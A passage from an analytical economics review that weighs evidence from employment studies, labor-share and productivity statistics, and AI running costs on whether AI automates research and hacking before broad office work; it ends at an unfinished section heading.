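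Household surveys cover a representative sample of people, including those without a job. But the monthly Current Population Survey reaches so few people aged 22 to 25 in any one occupation that its estimates for them are noisy. The American Community Survey is much larger, but its results come out only once a year, after a delay.

The result depends heavily on the data source. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed group by 13 percentage points in the ADP records, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, with a confidence interval that included zero. The gaps are similar for professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew *faster* in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights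 responses may explain some of the difference. So may a shift of jobs to employers outside the ADP sample, in which case those jobs still exist. The 19 percent estimate covers a set of mostly large firms, not the whole country.

### Studies that find little or blame something else

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. They found broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's 2026 results, summarized by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, again show little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment, and a follow-up that allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations found the same. The Stanford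 Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs?* reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked at who had actually adopted AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

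*effect = (change among adopters since November 2022) − (change among non-adopters over the same period)*

Danish workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After adjusting for that earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard found an effect on pay and hours close to zero and could rule out an average effect above 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

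That last result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI is reducing junior hiring, but it has two weaknesses. First, firms may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet. Junior hiring would then fall both at firms that use AI and at firms that don't, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect. Second, the data end before AI agents were in wide use.

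*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) proposes instead that junior hiring fell because remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and train, so firms prefer experienced people. It uses résumés covering 243 million new hires, and 407 million job ads, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. A difference of two standard deviations between occupations in either AI exposure or suitability for remote work, each considered separately, predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are considered together, the effect of remote work remains but that of AI mostly disappears.

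The effects of AI exposure and remote work are difficult to separate because the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be the ones people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Their adjustments show how much of the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups each rival explanation could account for. The figures cover workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026.

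| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

In these data, education is a more serious alternative explanation than remote work. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt them in any job that requires a degree. Or AI may be best at the skills colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Nobody can tell from these data which explanation is true.

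In the exposed occupations, employment of young people rose about 13 points by mid-2020 relative to the least exposed group, and has since fallen about 30. Reversing that pandemic boom accounts for the first 13 points of the fall, but the other 17 need another explanation.

The newest evidence covers people who left college in 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August with the same months of the previous four years. Unemployment had not spiked, and it had not risen significantly faster than among older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points but didn't change the conclusion. They found some link between unemployment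 in 2026 and remote work.

### How these results fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. If a graduate who hoped to be a programmer becomes a home health aide instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation, but unemployment does not rise. So the ADP gap can be real even though Fairlie and Wu found nothing unusual in unemployment. The Yale researchers study the whole workforce, where a shortfall of under 1 percent would be very hard to notice.

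A falling junior *share* need not mean fewer junior jobs either. If a firm with 30 juniors and 70 seniors hires ten more seniors, its junior share drops from 30 to 27 percent, but it still employs 30 juniors. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, found a similar pattern across 41 countries. The junior share fell at foreign branches of companies that adopted AI, mainly because those branches employed more senior staff.

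The studies also cover different periods. The Danish records end in December 2024 and Lambert and Schindler's data in 2025, while the ADP gap kept widening until at least June 2026. According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for other shocks, the decline became notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline in 2024 than in 2022, when it could do very little office work.

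The effects of remote work and AI on employment may be connected. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate pieces of routine, machine-readable work, which made them easier to automate later.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP records as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires after they allowed for remote work. The results from payroll records and online résumés therefore apparently still conflict. In his Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, Jed Kolko considers claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems a little too strict for young people at large US firms, whose difficulty in getting AI-exposed jobs is well documented, but it is fair to call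 claims about the cause premature.

### The breadth test

Which jobs disappear matters more than how many when judging the order in which AI acquires abilities. Losses confined to programmers would fit the narrow-first order, in which AI research and hacking ability advance ahead of economy-wide automation, because programming is the ordinary occupation closest to those two skills. Losses across occupations with little in common, such as programming, customer service and bookkeeping, would fit the broad-first order.

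The job losses in the ADP data extend well beyond programming. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded all computer occupations, their estimate for young workers hardly changed. Excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. Among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the most exposed shrank while the least exposed grew, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. Early-career employment rose in about 60 percent of the least exposed occupations but in only about 30 percent of the most exposed. SIEPR also reports that job ads for software developers grew faster over the past year than ads for other occupations, which would be unexpected if programmers were bearing most of the losses.

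The pattern appears across a broad range of office occupations, but it is limited to one age group and is very small in total. Nothing in the data resembles the mass unemployment among cognitive workers in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

Remote work and weaker schooling would also have spread losses across many kinds of office work, so the breadth of the losses doesn't by itself show that AI caused them. Even if AI did cause them, a firm can hire fewer juniors once AI does some of their tasks and senior staff take on the rest. The broad-first order requires AI to do whole jobs, which takes much more ability.

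Programmers' employment is also a poor measure of how good AI is at AI research and hacking. Demand for software may rise as it gets cheaper, and an AI company can keep hiring engineers while AI takes over more of its research. So the absence of heavy job losses among programmers is only weak evidence against the view that these abilities are advancing ahead of economy-wide automation.

A more demanding test would follow a few unrelated occupations separately and compare each with its own pre-pandemic trend. The case for broad-first would be much stronger if several of them lost experienced workers as well as beginners, and if the losses were larger at firms that had adopted AI. The Danish study looked for larger losses at such firms and did not find them.

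### Who uses AI at work

Surveys of AI use also help show how widely AI is automating work, since it can hardly have replaced people at tasks nobody uses it for. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey, conducted with the polling company Ipsos, that asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common knowledge-work tasks. Among people who do each task, the share using AI ranged from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing software and computer systems, and was 46 percent for analyzing data. One in five workers said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

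Many people use AI for these ten tasks, but few have it do all or nearly all of the work. About 10 percent of the people who design software do, compared with less than 7 percent for each of the other tasks. Software design also has the largest share of people using AI at all, though use for the other tasks is not negligible. All ten are office tasks, however, and Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that regular use is concentrated among white-collar, college-educated and higher-paid workers. Three in ten workers overall use AI at least weekly.

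Estimates for firms vary so much that a single figure means little without its definition. SIEPR lists these:

| Measure | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, in a Census Bureau survey | about 20% |
| Employed people, in a household survey | over 40% |
| Clients of Ramp, an expense-management company, that pay for AI | over 50% |
| Employees, according to executives of US firms | over 80% |

The share of firms that use AI is much lower than the share of workers those firms employ. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, 10 percent of firms have adopted it, but that firm employs 92 percent of the workers. Technology companies are also overrepresented among Ramp's clients.

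AI adoption has so far changed employment at few firms. In the Census Bureau's survey, 5 percent of firms report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 percent of executives said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

### How long job losses might take to appear

Stable employment figures cannot show that AI lacks broad ability, because employers take time to adopt AI. Even employers that have reorganized their work around it may never reduce their headcount. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

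To illustrate the delay, suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do half the jobs in an occupation. Employers adopt it at an even pace over five years. Each employer that adopts it lays nobody off but stops replacing the 15 percent of staff who leave each year, until half its jobs are gone.

| Time since AI became able to do the work | Fall in the occupation's employment |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5% |
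| 2 years | 6% |
| 3 years | 13% |
| 5 years | 31% |
| about 9 years | 50% |

The first year's fall is smaller than the margin of error in the American Community Survey comparison, which was about 3 points either way. An observer would have good evidence only in the second or third year, long after AI gained the ability.

The real delay could be much longer. Firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but SIEPR notes that measurable economic returns did not appear until the late 1990s. The delay could also be shorter, because employers can lay people off instead of waiting for them to leave, and because workers adopt AI without being told to. About 40 percent of the Danish workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work. A range of one to ten years covers most plausible cases, and that is too wide to work out from employment data when AI gained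 an ability.

The payroll figures for June 2026 mostly reflect employers' decisions about the AI of 2025 or earlier. Claude Fable 5's record score on the Remote Labor Index dates only from July, and the models that followed in autumn came too late to affect these figures. The figures would look the same even if AI had acquired broad ability in the second half of 2026.

Future data will also be easy to misread, because the people whom firms did not hire at 23 will be missing from the 26-to-30 group a few years later, even if AI never replaces anyone of that age. A gap that spreads slowly up the age groups may therefore come from the earlier hiring shortfall. A sudden gap among 45-year-olds or a rise in layoffs would be a new development. Employers could also keep their staff while a growing part of the income goes to the owners of AI, which would lower the labor share of income before it affected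 employment.

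## Reading the labor share, productivity and investment

Because national accounts record who receives the income from production, they can reveal automation that employment figures miss. But they also change with energy prices, recessions and investment booms, so a shift in them may have nothing to do with AI replacing people.

### How pay and output per hour set the labor share

The labor share is total pay, including benefits, divided by total income. Since the income from production equals the value of what people produce,

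*labor share = (hourly pay × hours worked) ÷ (price of output × quantity of output)*

which is the same as

*labor share = real hourly pay ÷ output per hour*

where real hourly pay means hourly pay divided by the price of output. The share falls whenever output per hour, also called labor productivity, grows faster than real hourly pay.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) supplies the numbers for a real example. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay at US businesses outside farming rose 3.7 percent, their prices rose 4.9 percent and their output per hour rose 2.2 percent. The new labor share as a fraction of the old one was therefore

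*1.037 ÷ (1.049 × 1.022) = 0.967*

The share ended the year at 52.9 percent, so it must have started at about 54.7 percent.

Most of that fall came from rising prices. If prices had risen only 1.9 percent, as they had the previous year, with the same growth in pay and productivity, the share would have ended at about 54.5 percent. Pay might also have grown more slowly with lower inflation, which would make the difference smaller. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows consumer prices rising at an annual rate of 5.3 percent that quarter, but 3.6 percent without food and energy, so part of the increase came from food and energy, whose higher prices are hardly a sign of automation.

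Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labor cost per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter. Prices still rose, so the labor share almost certainly fell again, this time mainly because productivity outpaced pay. Automation would have that effect, but so would an ordinary quarter of strong productivity growth.

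### Why published labor shares differ

| Measure | What counts as pay | Total it is divided by | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business labor share | Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of businesses outside farming | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Employee share of gross domestic income | Employees' pay and benefits only | All income from production in the country | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
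| The same share after depreciation | Employees' pay and benefits only | Gross domestic income minus the wear on buildings and equipment | About 60%, if depreciation is a sixth of income |

The 52.8 percent comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, which revises the first estimate of 52.9. The share is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) takes its 49.6 percent figure from the Commerce Department and adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to employees.

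Measures of the labor share treat self-employment differently because nobody can observe how much of a shop owner's income is pay for work and how much is profit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The employee share of gross domestic income counts none of their earnings as pay. If an accountant left a firm to work alone with AI tools, that share would fall even though the accountant still earned income from work.

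Depreciation is becoming more important because AI chips go out of date quickly. A data center owner who buys $100 million of chips that last four years must earn $25 million a year just to replace them. That money counts toward gross income but not toward pay, so more data centers lower the gross labor share even if their owners make no profit.

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, must use a different definition from the two official measures, since neither was close to 60 percent when AI began to spread. Someone who compared the 49.6 percent for late 2026 with that scenario would wrongly conclude that two thirds of the fall had already happened.

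### Growth, productivity and investment in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The acceleration came mainly from investment and government spending. The first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by software and the AI build-out.

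Building a data center adds to output whether or not the AI inside it replaces any workers, so the 4.3 percent is better evidence that companies expect AI to be useful than that AI is already doing people's work. Purchases by US consumers and private investors grew even faster, at 5.8 percent, but that figure includes imported goods, which statisticians subtract when they calculate the country's output.

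Productivity is a more direct measure of what automation should change. Output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is near the low end of yearly growth since early 2025, which has ranged from 2.0 to 2.9 percent. The figure will probably rise a little because it uses the first estimate of output. If the whole upward revision to output applied to nonfarm businesses and hours did not change, yearly productivity growth would be about 2.4 percent.

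Productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the twelve years before. The average since 1947 is also 2.1 percent, so the recent pace is a return to normal after a weak period. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

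### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab combines figures like these in its Transformation Tracker to look for signs that AI is driving explosive growth. As of May 2026, seven of the tracker's 12 indicators showed no evidence of such a transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. In a later version, the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), dated July 1, six showed no evidence, four mild evidence and two strong evidence. The researchers saw no decisive evidence of a transformation in either version.

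The two strong indicators are capital's share of income, which is roughly what remains after labor's share, and software and research as a share of companies' fixed assets. The mild ones in July were real interest rates, electricity generation, computing equipment as a share of all equipment, and software as a share of software and research assets. Growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity counted as neutral. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain, so it should rise if AI makes the whole economy more efficient.

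The capital share counts as strong evidence and total factor productivity as none because of how the researchers set their baseline. For each indicator, they fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019 and simulate how much the indicator would normally fluctuate. They center those fluctuations on the trend's level in 2010 instead of extending the trend to the present. A one-year average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence.

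An indicator that rises steadily can pass a fixed threshold without any change in its growth. For example, if an indicator rises by 0.3 points a year and the 95th percentile is 2.5 points above its 2010 level, it passes that threshold in 2018 and is almost 5 points above its 2010 level by 2026. The capital share behaves this way, since Stanford describes it as continuing its historical rise. The total factor productivity indicator is a growth rate, so it can reach the threshold only if efficiency improves faster than it usually did before 2020, which has not happened.

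The researchers chose this baseline deliberately because they regard a trend's persistence as evidence. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy is moving toward production with little labor. It is less helpful for judging whether AI has changed anything, because both strong ratings come from trends that began before modern AI. If all 12 indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, two or three would be expected to reach the mild or strong range by chance. Six did so in July, but several of them measure overlapping things, such as software and computing equipment.

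One neutral indicator that deserves more attention is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If machines were taking over production at every stage, this share would approach 100 percent. Stanford found that it was flat or slightly falling.

### Why a falling share fits both orders

The labor share was falling long before AI could do office work. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that it had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Phillips puts it mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, older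 forms of automation and changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026).

The AI boom itself can lower the share further without replacing workers. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 52. Chip companies and data center owners then earn an additional 3, and only 0.5 of that is pay:

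*52.5 ÷ 103 = 51.0 percent*

Suppose instead that there is no boom, but employers replace staff who earned 1 in total and keep the savings. Workers receive 51 out of 100, which is also 51.0 percent. The labor share is the same in both cases, although people lose their jobs only in the second case.

The first case is compatible with the narrow-first order. AI companies could spend enormous sums automating their own research, and their suppliers could make record profits, while everyone else went on working as before. The broad-first order predicts the second case. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share of income in the third quarter, but record profits would also occur in both cases.

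A stable labor share would not rule out broad automation either. If competition forced businesses to pass their savings on to customers, prices would fall, and the real pay of the remaining workers could keep up with productivity. The labor share is therefore weak evidence by itself, since it can also fall without broad automation.

### Looking for productivity gains across many industries

Broad automation should raise output per hour wherever employers use AI, from insurance to wholesale trade, while a boom in chips and data centers should raise it mainly in the industries that supply them. Productivity by industry would therefore help show whether AI research and hacking ability are advancing ahead of broad automation much better than any national total would.

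Syverson (2026) compares each sector's AI use with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–19 to 2019–25. A sector's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. AI use is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. If AI were already raising productivity, contributions should have risen most in the sectors that use it most.

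The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence of the order of automation. The later period begins three years before ChatGPT, so a gain could come from remote work or older software, which the same office-based sectors also adopted. A comparison starting in 2023 would be better, though with fewer years of data. The total also doesn't show whether a gain came from a few industries or many. If growth speeds up by 20 percentage points in an industry with 3 percent of all hours, it adds 0.6 points to the total, as much as if every industry sped up by 0.6 points. The median industry's growth would show the difference.

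Manufacturing output per hour rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter, compared with 3.6 percent for all businesses outside farming. Statisticians calculate the two figures differently, so the gap is approximate. It is also weak evidence about office work, because factories depend on physical tasks that AI will probably master later.

### What would be hard to explain without broad automation

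Each of the obvious alternatives can produce some of the expected changes but not all of them.

| Cause | Labor share | Output per hour outside AI and its suppliers | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom in chips and data centers | Falls | Changes little | Steady or rising |
| Jump in energy prices | Falls | Changes little | Steady |
| Recession with layoffs | Can move either way | May rise briefly | Fall along with output |
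| Broad automation | Probably falls within most industries | Rises and stays high | Flat or falling while output grows quickly |

The most convincing evidence of economy-wide automation would be productivity growth of 4 percent or more for two years in most industries, not just those that build or host AI, while total hours stayed flat or fell and output kept growing. The labor share would also have to fall within those industries, because the economy-wide share can fall simply when highly profitable chip and software companies become a larger part of the economy. Neither a recession nor a data center boom would explain this combination, since output would be growing fast and businesses such as wholesalers and insurers would need fewer hours for the same work.

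In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hours worked rose only 0.2 percent while output rose 2.5 percent. That pattern resembles one part of the combination, but slow growth in the number of workers would also hold down hours, and productivity growth was ordinary. The figures therefore show no broad automation large enough to stand out.

### How long delays and revisions would hide it

Third-quarter productivity figures came out on November 5, five weeks after the quarter ended, and gross domestic income figures came out on November 25, eight weeks after. A change that began in July therefore first appeared in the income figures almost five months later. Figures by industry take longer. Those for the second quarter came out on September 30, three months after that quarter ended, with the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State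 Personal Income* (2026).

Some of the early estimates then changed a great deal.

| Figure | First or early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth, second quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Output growth, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Productivity growth, fourth quarter of 2025 (annual rate) | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Increase in profits, second quarter of 2026 | $401 billion | $384 billion |

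Some revisions go back much further. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, which meant it had been underestimating productivity for up to two years.

Ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth further delay detection. Productivity grew at annual rates of 4.2 and 5.2 percent in the middle quarters of 2025, which might have looked like the start of an AI boom, and then slowed to 1.6 and 0.8 percent. If automation permanently raised the growth rate from 2 to 4 percent, year-over-year growth would be 2.5 percent after one quarter, 3 percent after two and 3.5 percent after three. Only the last exceeds the 3.3 percent reached in early 2024. Including publication time, the change would become visible after about ten months, and an observer who waited for industry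 data and the revised hours might need two years.

That delay begins only once employers start using AI. If Patel is right that AI that excels at AI research will come only about a year before generally capable AI, both could arrive before these statistics give any reliable sign of the latter.

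## Using the cost of running AI as a signal

Businesses rarely replace people with an AI that costs more than they do, so running costs can show, before employment or output changes, which jobs AI might take over. The price of a fixed level of performance is falling while the cost of the best available performance is rising, so observers who think AI is becoming very cheap and those who think the best AI is becoming too expensive to use can both be right.

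### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The price of a finished answer fell less, since newer models often write many more tokens per answer.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a whole test by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value.

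| Test | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mathematics contest problems | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A value below 1 would mean that prices rose, so the programming data are compatible with no progress. This is a drawback because programming is the closest of the three to AI research. The rate at which prices fell also depends on the level of performance. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

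Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also puts the yearly fall in cost at very roughly 5- to 10-fold. In its example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

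The price of using AI for real work may fall more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Developers make cheap models partly by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle on other tasks, and that very small models may never have strong general abilities.

### The cost of the best performance

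While the price of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the best result costs 10 times as much as before. The 3- to 18-fold estimate is rough because only five to seven models set records on each test.

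Higher spending explains much more of the progress in some fields than in others. With cost held fixed, scores on the science questions improved about half as fast as the record scores. On programming and contest mathematics, the record scores improved 12 to 14 percent faster than scores adjusted for cost. Growing budgets therefore seem to explain less of the progress in the skills closest to AI research, though the programming data are again limited.

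A larger bill matters less if the AI is also doing longer and more valuable work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord therefore calculated an "hourly" cost, the cost of a task at the model's 50 percent time horizon divided by the hours a person would need. Ord read the costs of several models off a 2025 METR chart. At their most economical task lengths, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising exponentially, but warned that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and might be several times too high.

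Critics of this calculation argue that it overstates the cost for another reason. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, which need a large budget. Dividing the budget for an eight-hour task by a two-hour horizon makes an hour of work look four times as expensive as it is. The critics went through METR's data run by run and found that successful runs near the horizon cost about 3 percent of a person's pay, with no upward trend across models. This method may understate the cost, because models tend to succeed on cheaper tasks. Still, it measures what the successful work cost, so it is the better guide to whether AI is affordable.

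Extra spending also improves results much more in some kinds of work than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
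| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

On short hacking tasks, all ten models studied were still improving at 50 million tokens. In medical conversations, a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. The programming result is weaker evidence because evaluators already allow large budgets there and the increase was less than twofold.

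### What each trend implies for the order

An attempt is worth paying for if

*chance of success × value of success > running cost + checking cost*

An employer should pay at most $40 for an AI attempt at a routine $50 office task with an 80 percent chance of success. An attack or research idea worth $10 million justifies spending $100,000, about the cost of Claude Mythos Preview's work on HAWK, even if the chance of success is 1 percent. High costs for frontier performance therefore favor its use in research and hacking before broader automation, because a single success can pay for many failures.

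When a given level of AI performance is cheap, it is more likely to be used widely in ordinary jobs. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that frontier models' share of business usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September, and that companies have begun to steer their staff toward mid-range models. Those businesses apparently have plenty of work that does not require the best AI.

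The time between the first expensive success and an affordable one is

*wait in years = log(present cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)*

Epoch AI imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 for the job. The price would fall to $500 in two years if it dropped tenfold a year, or in almost three if it dropped fivefold. An AI company or a government could pay $50,000 immediately, so AI could be in use for research and hacking two or three years before ordinary businesses could afford it, even if it became capable of research, hacking and ordinary business work on the same day.

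That example assumes an unusually large difference between the first price and the affordable one. Even from Ord's highest figure of $350 an hour, the price would fall to a software engineer's $120 within six to eight months. If the critics are right, successful AI work already costs far less than a person's, and price causes no delay. Running costs can lengthen a gap between narrow and broad use, but they are unlikely to create a long one by themselves.

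### The cost per accepted job

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by its chance of success to get the expected cost of a correct answer. Someone also has to check paid work, including the attempts that fail, so a more complete formula is

*cost per accepted job = (running cost + checking cost) ÷ acceptance rate*

The table applies it to a $600 freelance project, roughly the average on the Remote Labor Index, using the July 2026 acceptance rate of 16 percent.

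| Running cost per attempt | Cost per accepted job with a $10 check | Cost per accepted job with a $100 check |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $1,000 | $1,563 |
| $15 | $156 | $719 |
| $5 | $94 | $656 |
| Free | $63 | $625 |

If each attempt costs $5 to run and $10 to check, an accepted project costs about $94, far less than the human's $600. If checking costs $100, an accepted project costs about $656, and the AI would be more expensive than the human even if it were free to run. A 50 percent acceptance rate would reduce the $656 to $210. The running cost matters a great deal at $150, which was Fable 5's spending limit. After a year or two of falling prices it would hardly matter, and further savings would have to come from cheaper checking or a higher acceptance rate.

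These figures are averages over many projects. Erol and colleagues' formula assumes that attempts are independent, so the figures give the cost of finishing one *particular* project only if every retry has a 16 percent chance of success regardless of earlier failures. In practice, an AI that fails a job often fails it again for the same reason. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and on FrontierMath 90 percent of the benefit of resubmitting came within three submissions. If an AI can do 16 percent of projects every time and the rest never, retrying the rest adds to the cost without finishing any of them.

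A sensible client would try the AI once and hire a person if it failed. With the $10 check, the expected cost of a project is

*$5 + $10 + 0.84 × $600 = $519*

The client saves $81, much less than the $506 one might infer from the $94 figure. With the $100 check, the expected cost is $609, so the client would do better to hire the person without trying the AI first. Trying the AI saves money only if running and checking it cost less than $96 in total, which is 16 percent of $600.

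A cheap check may also miss faults. Suppose it passes all good work and 5 percent of bad work. If 16 out of 100 projects are good, the client accepts those 16 and about 4 of the 84 bad ones, so about a fifth of the accepted work is faulty. That share would be much smaller at a higher success rate.

Some narrow abilities have an advantage because their results are cheap to check. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. AI research benefits less consistently because confirming some results requires expensive training runs. Checking an architect's drawings or a legal opinion takes a professional's time.

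If nobody checks each result, an employer needs an AI that succeeds every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and compared two costs, both of which include the cost of failed attempts.

| Model | Cost per successful attempt | Cost per task that succeeded all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.48 | $13.30 |

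The figures in the last column cover 20 attempts per task, so they would be higher even for a perfect model. But the models also rank differently by cost per reliable task than by cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from cheapest to third cheapest, while GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. An employer who looked only at the cost per success could choose the wrong model.

### Why prices are a poor guide to costs

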